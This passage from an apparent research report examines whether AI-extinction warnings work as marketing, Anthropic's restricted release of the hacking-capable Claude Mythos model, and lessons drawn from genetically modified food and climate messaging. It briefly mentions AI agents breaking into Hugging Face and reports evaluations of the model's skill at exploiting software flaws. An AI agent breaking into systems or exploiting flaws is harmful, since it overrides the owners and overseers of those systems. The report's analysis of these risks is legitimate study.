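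The lesson for editors is that what an article reports about AI probably matters more than the verbs it uses. But the packet combined a report by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a piece of Anthropic's own research. The results don't show which of the three changed people's minds, or whether readers believed Anthropic as readily as they believed Hinton.

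### The argument that warnings sell AI

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, gives the most careful version of the marketing argument. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share offerings, and that companies of such value need to be selling something enormously powerful. An AI that could end civilisation, he jokes, can "surely handle some work emails". Put in order, the argument runs:

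1. Anyone who warns that AI could kill everybody is also saying that AI is extremely powerful.
2. AI companies gain when people believe this. Investors supply more money, customers expect more of the product, and lawmakers may write rules that suit established firms.
3. The public should therefore discount the warnings.

Serazio argues for the first two claims but not the last. He accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks the warnings help sell AI, "intentional or not".

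Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, describes stories about rogue agents as a way to get press and impress investors, and considers the companies the greater threat. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, adds that doomsday talk prepares the ground for protectionist laws and distances executives from their own bad decisions. David Marcus (2026) makes the charge from the right in a Fox News column, *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems*, accusing the companies of using talk of extinction to avoid subjects such as social media addiction and biased algorithms.

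A warning about AI implies that it is powerful, but readers may not take that as praise. The Doomsday packet made people think worse of AI and of the tests meant to keep it safe. It did not make them noticeably more impressed, since the share who expected AI to match doctors went from 35% to 31%. More of them expected AI to replace human experts, which hints that the packet impressed them, but that result was inconclusive too. The packet was a poor advertisement to the public. AI companies also seem to avoid apocalyptic themes in their paid advertising. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI found that they promised efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment.

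Investors, a different audience, may care more about power than safety. Serazio notes that the industry has attracted hundreds of billions of dollars since the open letter of March 2023. But AI also became far more capable in that time, which would have drawn investors without any warnings. A company can also advertise its product's power by forecasting enormous profits, without suggesting that the product may turn against its owner. To show that alarm helps attract investment, these writers would need evidence that investors pay more when a company sounds frightened than when it sounds confident, and none offers any.

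Seymour describes a subtler way that warnings can benefit an AI company. If AI is so dangerous that someone conscientious must build it before someone reckless does, the danger justifies the company's existence. This reasoning explains why people who fear AI keep building it, and it could help a company recruit staff and defend itself against critics. Seymour thinks the people who issue the warnings are sincere.

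### Warnings from people with less to gain

Seymour's own history is evidence against the charge that the warnings are marketing. If they were, they should come mainly from people with something to sell, and should have begun once there was a product. Seymour traces the theory of AI takeover to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and writes that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. David Marcus's headline therefore has the order backwards, because the fear helped to produce the companies, although they may have found it useful since.

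Hinton left his job at Google before warning the public in 2023. Nate Soares, who argued the opposite side from Marx in the same publication, wants companies to stop building more powerful systems, which would be an odd demand if he were trying to market their products.

The charge is harder to apply to Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the September coverage. He wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Bode dismisses him as someone who had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had already made a small fortune. That leaves out his earlier job at OpenAI. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, puts Coxon's time at the two companies at about three years, most of it at OpenAI. The money is a fairer point, since people who leave a company may keep shares in it. But if Coxon wanted those shares to rise, he had easier ways to help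 than accusing his employer of gambling with people's lives.

People outside the companies can still be misled by them. A professor who has never owned a share may take a firm's account of its own model at face value, which is exactly what Vinsel meant by criti-hype. Such a professor can answer the charge of salesmanship by pointing to their independence, but to answer the charge of gullibility they have to check the firm's claims.

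### What a motive can show

A motive does not settle whether a claim is true. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. A motive can make a warning less informative, though, and Bayes factors can be used to work out by how much.

A warning deserves more weight when giving it harms the speaker than when it benefits them, as some invented probabilities illustrate. Suppose a chief executive would issue a public warning with a probability of 90% if the company's researchers were seriously worried and 60% if they were not, because the publicity is welcome either way. The warning is then only 1.5 times as likely if the researchers are worried, so a reader who had put the chance that they were worried at 10% should raise it to about 14%. Now suppose a researcher would resign in public with a probability of 5% if colleagues were seriously worried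 and 1% if they were not. The resignation is five times as likely if they are worried, so the same reader should go from 10% to about 36%.

If an executive would issue the same warning whatever the facts, the warning gives readers no reason to raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Writers who frame warnings as marketing often go from saying that a warning proves little to saying that the danger is imaginary, a claim that only evidence about AI could support.

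Even a factor of 5 concerns only what researchers believe, and researchers can be mistaken. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about today's AI, makes this distinction. He tells viewers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but he thinks Coxon can testify to what people inside the two companies are thinking. He says Coxon is speculating or outside his expertise on other matters, and that the media too rarely separate the two kinds of claim.

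Seymour does make an argument about AI itself. He says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that people who warn of a takeover describe a model's regular behaviour as a goal and then treat that description as a cause. The merit of this argument doesn't depend on who is selling shares. One reply is that the behaviour causes the damage, whether or not it is called a goal. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July didn't need goals in Seymour's sense to get in.

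### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it did not plan to make it generally available because of its skill at hacking. Selected organisations would use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and about 40 other organisations also got access, according to Fortune (2026). The announcement is a strong example of a warning that doubles as advertising, because it warned the public about the model while giving it to some of the world's largest corporate customers.

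Outsiders disagreed at once. The software developer Simon Willison thought the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who objected that Anthropic was announcing a powerful model that others could not evaluate, and suspected the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden". The objection has merit, because keeping a dangerous model from the public also keeps it from most of the people who could check whether it is dangerous. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell an honest company from a boastful one.

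Some outsiders did get to test the model, including the British government's AI Security Institute. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that the model was a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. It added that AI's hacking skills were already improving rapidly. The institute showed that the model could break into vulnerable systems. But it could not establish whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

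In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find to decide whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch distinguished between finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, which means writing an attack that uses the flaw to break in. The sceptics' argument had treated these two skills as one.

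- **Exploiting flaws.** Epoch found a large and real jump. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in earlier models, and well ahead of GPT-5.5.
- **Finding flaws.** Here the gain was unclear. The participants in Project Glasswing reported many more flaws than usual, but spending on the search had also surged, and a weaker model with the same budget might have found many of them.

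Anthropic's warning was therefore sound on exploitation but unproven on discovery. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin responded to the complaint that his explainer video about the model had been too alarmist, and described himself as "50/50" on the question. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with added safeguards, but this doesn't settle the question either. A sceptic could argue that such a quick release suggests the danger was overstated. But Anthropic had already said in April that it hoped to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards, so the release also fits its original account.

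A reader who dismissed the April announcement as marketing would have been right that it had promotional value but wrong about exploitation, which is what an attacker needs.

### Trust in AI companies and support for rules

Many Americans were ready to hear that AI companies could not be relied on. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September after three weeks of news stories about extinction, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. A single poll cannot show whether this distrust came from the warnings, the accusations of salesmanship or years of dislike for technology companies. The makers of genetically modified food met similar distrust.

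In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Most of the public, then, distrusted the executives but shared the worry they had been voicing. Distrust of the people giving a warning evidently doesn't always lead the public to dismiss it.

Distrust of companies and fear of AI tend to go together. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. The survey measured trust in AI companies, government and AI systems, along with perceived risk, which covered harm to the respondent, the country and future generations as well as extinction. The paper estimated how strongly each of these predicted support for slowing AI development and for banning its most advanced forms, controlling for the others and for characteristics such as age, sex and politics. The figures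 below give the change in support, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation.

| Predictor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |

People who trusted the companies less were more supportive of slowing AI down, but perceived risk mattered more than three times as much. A story that presents warnings as marketing may reduce trust in the companies, which goes with more support for slowing AI down, but it may also persuade readers that the danger is small, which goes with less. Exposing a sales pitch may therefore not lead to tougher rules.

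If the story lowers both trust and perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations, and the associations in the table are causal, the loss of trust would add 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.03 to support for slowing AI, and the drop in perceived risk would subtract 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.10. Trust would have to fall 3.5 times as far as perceived risk for support to stay the same. This calculation might not apply to readers who conclude that the companies are lying about extinction but doing harm in other ways, because their perceived risk need not fall at all.

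The associations may not be causal. People who simply dislike AI will tend to report high risk and low trust and to favour restrictions, and a survey that measures everything at once can't separate these. The measure of trust in companies also included whether an AI's creators can control every version of it, which is close to a question about risk. The data are also three years old. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a German survey of 1,506 respondents from the same summer and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political leaning and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate, but the survey did not measure trust in AI companies.

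An experiment could do better by giving people the same warning from different speakers, or by telling some of them what the speaker stands to gain. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, Palm and colleagues, and Hou and colleagues did neither. The Engagious focus groups come closest, but the August script dropped the three executives and added the Hugging Face break-in at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

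A simple experiment could test how the marketing charge affects support for regulation. Participants would read the same warning, randomly attributed to a chief executive, a researcher who had resigned or a university scientist with no ties to the industry. Half of those who read the executive's version would also learn that the company was about to sell shares. If that note lowered trust in the company but did not change perceived risk, the marketing frame would probably strengthen support for regulation. If it lowered both, the Bullock figures suggest that the frame would weaken support.

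## Trust and amplified risk: the case of genetically modified food

Researchers have tracked public opinion on genetically modified food for decades, far longer than they have tracked opinion on AI. Scientists make such food by altering a crop's genes in the laboratory, for example so that maize produces its own insecticide. Most scientists believe the food is safe to eat, but many shoppers remain unconvinced. The dispute has lasted long enough to show how the public can come to fear something that experts consider a small danger, and whether that fear fades when news coverage declines.

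### How a society enlarges or shrinks a danger

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) is the usual starting point. It proposed a framework to explain why minor hazards sometimes cause great alarm. Radiation from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania will probably kill nobody. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, increased public opposition to nuclear power and led to stricter regulation. The public showed little interest in some much deadlier hazards, including smoking and driving without seat belts.

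They compare society to a stereo receiver, which can turn a signal up or down. News of a danger passes through "amplification stations" such as scientists, regulators, reporters, campaigners and friends. Each of them passes on part of the message and adds an interpretation. Kasperson and his co-authors identify four features of the information that can make a danger seem larger:

- **Volume.** Repeated stories direct attention to a hazard and revive old fears about it, even if the coverage is balanced.
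- **Dispute.** When experts argue in public, people begin to doubt that anyone understands the danger.
- **Dramatisation.** During the Three Mile Island accident, reporters passed on a warning that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days.
- **Symbols.** Some words and pictures bring others to mind, as nuclear energy does with mushroom clouds.

How people respond then depends on what they think the event reveals, known in the framework as its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because everyone understands trains. A small accident in a genetics laboratory can frighten a whole country if people take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control. The effects may also spread to people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin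 Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%.

The framework is more useful for raising research questions than for answering them. Bearth and Siegrist (2022) point out in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework* that it has too many interdependent parts to test as a model. A report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, HSE (2001), similarly concluded that, although useful for research, the framework could not fully explain how varied media affect people who use them in sophisticated ways. Researchers have therefore tested one link at a time, such as the link between the volume of coverage and risk perception.

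The word "amplification" also suggests that somebody knows the correct level of concern. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk for the public to distort, but they mainly try to explain why public concern differs from expert assessment. That comparison is at least possible for genetically modified food, since scientists broadly agree that it is safe to eat.

People other than reporters can also amplify a warning. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an earlier experiment in which a message about a controversial subject passed along a chain of people and the risk it described grew with retelling. However, *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, cites an argument that a message can spread further online without causing more alarm.

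### Britain before, during and after the coverage

The best-known test comes from Britain, where newspapers and broadcasters covered the risks of modified food heavily in the spring of 1999. A scientist had claimed on television that modified potatoes harmed the rats that ate them, and Prince Charles had spoken out against the technology. Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The Media and Genetically Modified Foods*, compared attitudes before, during and after the increase in coverage. They measured three outcomes, which behaved differently:

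- Risk perception rose with the coverage and fell again afterwards.
- People came to see less benefit in modified food, and this did not recover when the coverage subsided.
- Trust in the institutions responsible for protecting the public did not change.

Frewer and colleagues describe the loss of perceived benefit as apparently permanent. That is probably too strong, since *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* says the loss lasted at least a year after the first reports. Because the whole country received the coverage, there was no comparison group, and something else could have worried people that spring. Still, any other explanation would have to account for both the rise and the fall in risk perception.

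Perceived benefits may have stayed low after the fear had passed because the coverage led shoppers to ask what a modified tomato would do for them, and nobody gave them a good answer later. Nuclear power offers some support for the idea that perceived benefits matter at least as much as fear. Bearth and Siegrist report that the fall in public acceptance after the 2011 Fukushima disaster was more closely linked to a loss of perceived benefit than to a rise in perceived risk.

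Attitudes to genetically modified food did not turn positive as news coverage faded. In a research review for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, Rowe and Watermeyer found that opposition and concern had lasted for at least 20 years, along with much ambivalence. People thought the food was unnatural and doubted that it was necessary. They also warned that there were too few large long-term studies to say firmly how attitudes had changed. A burst of coverage may thus add temporary fear to a more lasting reluctance.

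Public concern about genetically modified food did not make it a high priority. In Ipsos' *GM Food*, a 2002 British poll, 20% of respondents rated the issue "very important" to them, compared with 42% for work and 60% for terrorism. Only 296 people answered the question about food, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance. Asking respondents to rank the issues directly might have put food even further behind.

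### Where trust comes in

Shoppers can't inspect the genes in a bag of maize flour, so they have to decide whom to believe. Bearth and Siegrist call this a trust heuristic, a short cut that replaces a judgement people can't make with one they can. For example, if one agency tells people to avoid cucumbers during an outbreak of food poisoning and another tells them to avoid sprouts, people tend to follow the agency they trust more. The same story about a modified crop could therefore alarm someone who distrusts the regulator but not someone who trusts it more.

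Australian surveys fit this account. *Attitudes to genetically modified food over time* (Marques, Critchley and Walshe, 2015) analysed nationally representative samples that included 8,821 people over ten years. Australians were less positive about genetically modified animals than about modified plants, especially in years of heavy media coverage. People who had more trust in scientists and regulators were also more positive about the technology.

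These surveys can't show whether trust shapes attitudes or attitudes shape trust. Ten years of surveys also give at most ten observations of media coverage, too few to separate its effect from the effects of other events in the same years.

Studies elsewhere have found similar associations, though not always with the same institutions. The review *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides* describes a 2015 survey of 1,208 Dutch people, in which those who were positive about science and technology also had more trust in government and business. In a survey of 1,091 people in China, trust in industry was associated with lower perceived risk, while trust in public bodies was associated with higher perceived benefit. Li, Pang and Yu (2026), in *Scientific, social, ecological rationality and public attitudes toward genetically modified food*, surveyed 1,020 Chinese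 city residents and found that trust in institutions predicted attitudes.

An experiment gives firmer evidence that organisations can influence how much people trust them. In *Open and transparent research practices and public perceptions of the trustworthiness*, Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues found that participants who were told the industry carried out its research openly rated both universities and companies working on modified crops as more trustworthy. Universities scored higher than companies overall. The evidence that greater trust leads to greater acceptance still comes from the surveys.

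The British and Australian results seem to conflict, since trust predicted attitudes in Australia, but in Britain attitudes changed while trust did not. Both could be right if trust is a fairly stable opinion that affects how people interpret the news. If so, a month of alarming stories would mainly affect people who already distrusted the regulator. Frewer and colleagues would have needed to compare trusting and distrustful people to test this.

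### Facts that arrive after an opinion

Scientists who support modified crops have often assumed that the public lacks facts. In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies*, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen (2011) tested how much difference facts make, using experiments on modified food and carbon nanotubes (microscopic tubes of carbon atoms). The experiments included competing arguments, some supported by facts and some not, and also examined how people treat new information once they have an opinion.

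Facts affected opinions no more than background factors such as people's values did, and adding a fact to an argument made it little more persuasive. This is good evidence for emphasis framing, because it suggests that stressing a consideration can influence opinion even without new information.

Once participants had formed clear opinions, they judged later facts in ways that favoured those opinions, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. People who do this may feel they are weighing the evidence fairly, but they readily accept what suits them and look harder for flaws in the rest. Suppose one person first hears that modified crops could feed the hungry, and another first hears that their pollen kills butterflies. If both later read that a modified crop raised harvests by 5%, the first may see progress, while the second may think the gain is too small to justify the harm to butterflies.

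If this is how opinions form, the first frame people encounter has an advantage over later ones. A correction that would have persuaded them in the first week may fail a year later. Opinions can also come from party loyalty rather than the news, as has happened with climate change.

### Vermont's labels

In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on food "produced with genetic engineering". Scientific organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had opposed compulsory labels, and a common worry was that shoppers would read them as warnings. The law took effect on 1 July 2016. Later that month, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it, but the labels stayed on many packets for months.

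Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, used the episode to study real product labels. They combined 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the United States. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere, so that a nationwide shift is not mistaken for an effect of the labels. The average answers below are on scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most opposed or concerned.

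| Survey | Opposition in Vermont | Concern in the rest of the US |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Between the surveys taken before the labels and those taken after, opposition fell on average by 0.24 points in Vermont and rose by 0.04 elsewhere. The estimated effect of the labels is the difference between these changes, a fall of 0.28 points. When Kolodinsky and Lusk allowed Vermont and the rest of the country to follow separate trends, the estimate grew to 0.59. Their main finding, that labels reduced opposition by 19%, is based on the larger estimate.

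That figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. It is 0.59 divided by the level of opposition after the labels. Dividing by the level the model implies without labels gives 16%, and the simpler estimate of 0.28 gives about 7%. The 0.59 estimate also assumes that Vermont's opposition would have kept rising as it did before 2016. The March 2016 survey may instead have caught a temporary peak, since by March 2017 opposition was almost back to its March 2014 level. The national average was the same in March 2014 and March 2017, so comparing those two months shows practically no effect.

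The questions also differed. Interviewers asked people in Vermont by telephone whether they supported or opposed modified organisms in the food supply. Respondents to the national survey reported online how concerned they were that modified food would be a health hazard in the next two weeks. The method can remove a constant difference between the two questions, but it assumes that answers to both would otherwise have moved together.

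The study makes it unlikely that plain labels caused the alarm opponents had predicted. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give shoppers a sense of control, which earlier research had linked to lower risk perception. Lusk also suggested, in a Purdue University article by Wallheimer, that people who see the label on a brand they like may decide that ingredients good enough for the company are good enough for them.

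### Why Europe and the United States chose different rules

American regulators decided early that genetically modified food needed no law of its own. In 1986, the Reagan administration divided responsibility among three existing agencies, which would judge the product rather than the process used to make it. The agencies considered risks to health and the environment. When the Food and Drug Administration reviewed a genetically modified hormone for dairy cows, it ruled that social and economic concerns could not affect its decision or justify requiring a label.

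European governments treated genetic modification as a distinctive process with social consequences, and in several countries consumer groups, trade unions and environmentalists took part in the decisions. In 1998, the European Union set up a system of labelling and tracing that in practice blocked American imports. The EU approved a few products in 2004 but left thirty others pending.

This account of the two systems comes from Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*. They also analysed 767 articles on modified crops in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 1978 to 2004. They scored each frame in each article 0 if absent, 1 if present and 2 if dominant, then averaged the scores within each of six periods. The table compares each frame's highest average with its average in coverage of stem cell research, which became a major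 political dispute in 2001.

| Frame | Modified crops, highest average | Stem cells, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and regulation | 1.48 (1980–87) | 0.70 |
| Markets and competition | 1.21 (1995–97) | 0.12 |
| Political strategy and conflict | 0.63 (2003–04) | 1.02 |
| Ethics and morality | 0.38 (2003–04) | 0.62 |

Reporters mostly treated genetically modified crops as a matter for regulators and investors. Scientific uncertainty was the only dramatic frame of similar prominence, averaging 1.17 in 1980–87 and 1.05 in 2000–02. Nisbet and Huge argue that technical coverage discourages new people from joining a dispute, which leaves decisions to the agencies, scientists and companies already involved. Stories about ethics or political conflict attract a wider public and more political reporters.

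The StarLink affair of 2000 is a good test of how much one dramatic event can change. StarLink was a genetically modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed because it might cause allergies. Campaigners had Taco Bell taco shells tested and found traces of it, and the *Washington Post* reported this that September. Kraft recalled the shells, other companies recalled millions of boxes, and StarLink's maker lost an estimated $100 million. But polls showed little public concern, and the rules barely changed.

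News of StarLink competed for space with the disputed presidential election. Even in 2000, when their coverage of modified crops peaked, the two newspapers ran only 155 articles on them, compared with 234 on climate change and more than a thousand on the election. Business and science reporters wrote most of the StarLink stories and presented the episode as a problem for the industry and its regulators.

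The dates also limit how far coverage can explain the differences between American and European rules. The two newspapers published only 26 articles on modified crops in 1986, the year of the American framework, and fewer than 20 a year through most of the 1990s. Press pressure therefore did not produce the American rules, but the lack of attention probably helped the industry keep them. Europe's new system dates from 1998, so the heavy British coverage of 1999 came too late to have caused it, though it may have made the policy harder to abandon.

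Nisbet and Huge did not analyse European newspapers, so their scores can't show that different frames caused the different policies. Public distrust may have mattered more than framing. In March 1996, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of saying beef was safe. That could have made Britons readier to believe warnings about modified food three years later.

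Politics can also determine the frame. *Mass media framing of biotechnology* (2007) found that international events influenced coverage in different places, but reporters gave them a local meaning. Coverage of Fukushima followed the same pattern. German and Swiss reporters discussed what the disaster meant for their own reactors, while French and British ones concentrated on the tsunami. Germany, where opposition to nuclear power was decades old, then sped up its withdrawal from it. Bearth and Siegrist think the coverage had some influence on how the public responded, but they can't separate this from the effect of each country's existing politics on its newspapers.

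### What carries over to AI

The concept of signal value fits the events of 2026 well. Kasperson and colleagues gave examples of events that could alarm people far beyond their immediate effects, including the resignation of regulators or company officials "in 'conscience'", which suggests that managers are hiding a danger. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic closely matches that example. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, but like a small accident in a genetics laboratory, it suggested that the people in charge had lost control.

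Calling the public's reaction "amplified" makes less sense for AI than for genetically modified food, because specialists such as Evan Hubinger and Gary Marcus disagree widely about the risk of extinction. Without an agreed expert estimate, nobody can say whether the news has made the public too worried or not worried enough.

People also learn about AI by using it. British shoppers in 1999 had little experience of genetically modified food to weigh against the news stories, and many saw no benefit in it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to write letters already has an opinion about what it is good for, which alarming coverage may not easily change. But direct experience can also mislead. Kasperson and colleagues note that driving tends to reassure people about cars, and a helpful chatbot may reassure its user about future systems that are much harder to control. A translator whose clients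 have switched to AI would be less reassured.

Labels are a weaker remedy for AI than for genetically modified food. If Vermont's labels calmed people by giving them control, it was because shoppers could choose not to buy the food. A label on an AI-written article lets readers skip it, but a job applicant can't avoid an employer's hiring software, and nobody could opt out of a system that escaped human control.

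Warnings about genetically modified food came from its opponents, while Monsanto, the leading company, ran a worldwide campaign to promote the benefits. People who trusted the industry therefore had reason to worry less, which matches the Chinese survey. AI executives promise great benefits but also warn of catastrophe, so people who trust them might end up more afraid. This makes the food research a poor guide to how trust in AI companies affects fear, though its findings on trust in regulators may apply more directly.

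The British pattern of rising and falling fear is less likely to repeat neatly with AI, because AI changes so quickly. Modified food changed little between the spring of 1999 and the following year, so there was little to renew people's fear once reporters lost interest. New AI models appear within months of each other, and any of them could cause an incident that revives the story. But motivated reasoning may keep such incidents from renewing people's fear. Someone who decided in 2023 that chatbots were unreliable toys could dismiss news of the Hugging Face break-in as more hype, even though the systems involved were far more capable than the ones that person had tried.

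## Reframing, rival frames and party cues: the case of climate change

Climate change became a major dispute between the American parties, unlike genetically modified food. *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication* (Hart and Nisbet, 2012) reports that Democrats were 16 percentage points more likely than Republicans to blame rising temperatures mainly on human activity in 2003, and 29 points more likely by 2008.

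Many climate campaigners hoped to win over doubters by changing the argument. A Republican who dislikes environmental rules might accept them if they mean cleaner air for her children. People who want rules for AI can similarly argue for safety tests by talking about extinction, children, jobs or national security. Climate researchers have tested new arguments for old policies many times, and have also tested a rival explanation of public opinion, that people mostly follow their party's leaders.

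### New reasons for the same policy

Public health looked like the most promising new angle. In December 2010, researchers gave each of 1,127 Americans one of three news articles of about 610 words on climate change. The articles stressed health, national security or damage to ecosystems. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry.

The health article produced the most hope and the least anger. The security article, which some campaigners had expected to appeal to conservatives, produced the most anger, especially among people who doubted or dismissed climate change. Perhaps they felt that someone was using a value they cared about to win their support for a cause they did not believe in.

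The differences in hope between the articles were only marginally significant, and a hopeful reader does not necessarily support a policy. The experiment also had no group that read about something else, so it can't show whether any of the articles was better than none.

In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath ran two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. They gave people one of several reasons for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The usual reason was to reduce the risks of climate change, and the alternatives were new technology and green jobs, stronger communities, and better health. They then asked about support for government policy, willingness to change personal behaviour, and willingness to act as an environmentally minded citizen.

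None of the alternatives did significantly better than the usual argument on any of these measures, including among people who did not think climate change was serious. In that group, some of the larger estimates pointed towards less support, though chance could explain them.

Everyone in these experiments read some argument for climate policy, so the result shows only that the newer arguments were no better than the old one, not that arguments are useless. Bernauer and McGrath accept that other wording, pictures or a different sample might have produced an effect. But they think the newer arguments did no better mainly because people had already heard years of claims and counterclaims, which researchers call pretreatment. If that is right, frames about AI should have had more influence in 2023, when most people had heard little about it, than they will after the coverage of autumn 2026.

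They also found that many people who did not consider climate change a serious problem still supported government action on it, although they were overwhelmingly against making an effort themselves. Similarly, participants in the July 2026 Engagious focus groups backed all six proposed AI measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may not need to change how people see a risk to win their approval for a policy.

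Bernauer and McGrath also suspected that journals had published too few failed experiments, which would make framing look stronger than it is. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem because the journal accepted the study's plan before there were results. The researchers first repeated earlier experiments on three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that the strategies worked. They then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

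The short messages about climate change worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, which is evidence against the idea that each party needs its own argument. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, telling people that scientists agree humans are changing the climate did the most to convince them that the world had warmed. But Voelkel said that such messages "do not permanently fix the problem".

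*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) also found the largest effect on factual knowledge. Among 10,527 people, a message about the consensus substantially reduced misperceptions (*d* = 0.47) but only slightly increased belief in climate change. Specialists disagree about extinction risk from AI, so there is no equivalent message for it.

Another way to tailor an argument is to match it to the reader's moral values, for example by stressing loyalty for readers who prize it. *Green and Good?* (2024) tested five moral frames on 715 American adults. Matching the frame to the reader's values did not raise support for climate policy, although a mismatch made readers rate the message as less effective.

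### Messages that backfire

Some climate messages seem to have backfired. Hart and Nisbet recruited 240 adults at shopping malls in rural upstate New York. A third read no story. The rest read an invented news story reporting that climate change could spread diseases such as West Nile virus among people who work outdoors. The story named and pictured eight farmers at risk, who lived in upstate New York in one version and in Georgia or France in the other.

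The researchers then measured support for government action on a scale from 3 to 21. Neither story changed average support, but the effects differed by party. The table gives approximate changes compared with people who read no story, calculated from the paper's published coefficients.

| Reader | Local farmers | Distant farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Average participant | +0.5 | 0.0 |
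| Republican | −0.4 | −1.7 |

The story about distant farmers increased support among Democrats by roughly 0.4 standard deviations and reduced it by about the same amount among Republicans. Hart and Nisbet explain this by motivated reasoning. Republicans who did not want to accept the story's implications could tell themselves that the victims were nothing like them, which was harder when the victims were neighbours.

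The sample is small for such a claim. About 80 people read each version, and the sample leaned Democratic, so the estimate for Republicans depends on perhaps 25 people per group.

*Boomerangs versus Javelins*, a later paper by Jack Zhou, found backfire more widely. Zhou gave Republicans various arguments for government action or personal engagement on climate change. Many of the arguments had the opposite of their intended effect, and readers also became more certain of their views. In a commentary on the results, Zhou (2016) wrote that the effects were two to three times as large among Republicans with a strong interest in politics, who made up about a third of the party's supporters in the sample.

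More recent evidence makes backfire look unusual. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) picked 60 real news articles from millions, choosing those that other participants had predicted would be most persuasive to someone who doubted climate change. They then recruited 1,000 American sceptics, two-thirds of whom read one of the 60 articles while the rest read about space exploration or education.

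The articles raised concern among sceptics by more than 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone at the 50th percentile of concern to about the 58th. When asked before the experiment, climate advocates had predicted no change among sceptics, and sceptics had predicted that the articles would make other sceptics more sceptical. Overall, the articles did not change support for climate policy, plans to behave differently or donations of real money. Support for policy did rise among the weaker sceptics, while the strongest sceptics showed mild negative emotions.

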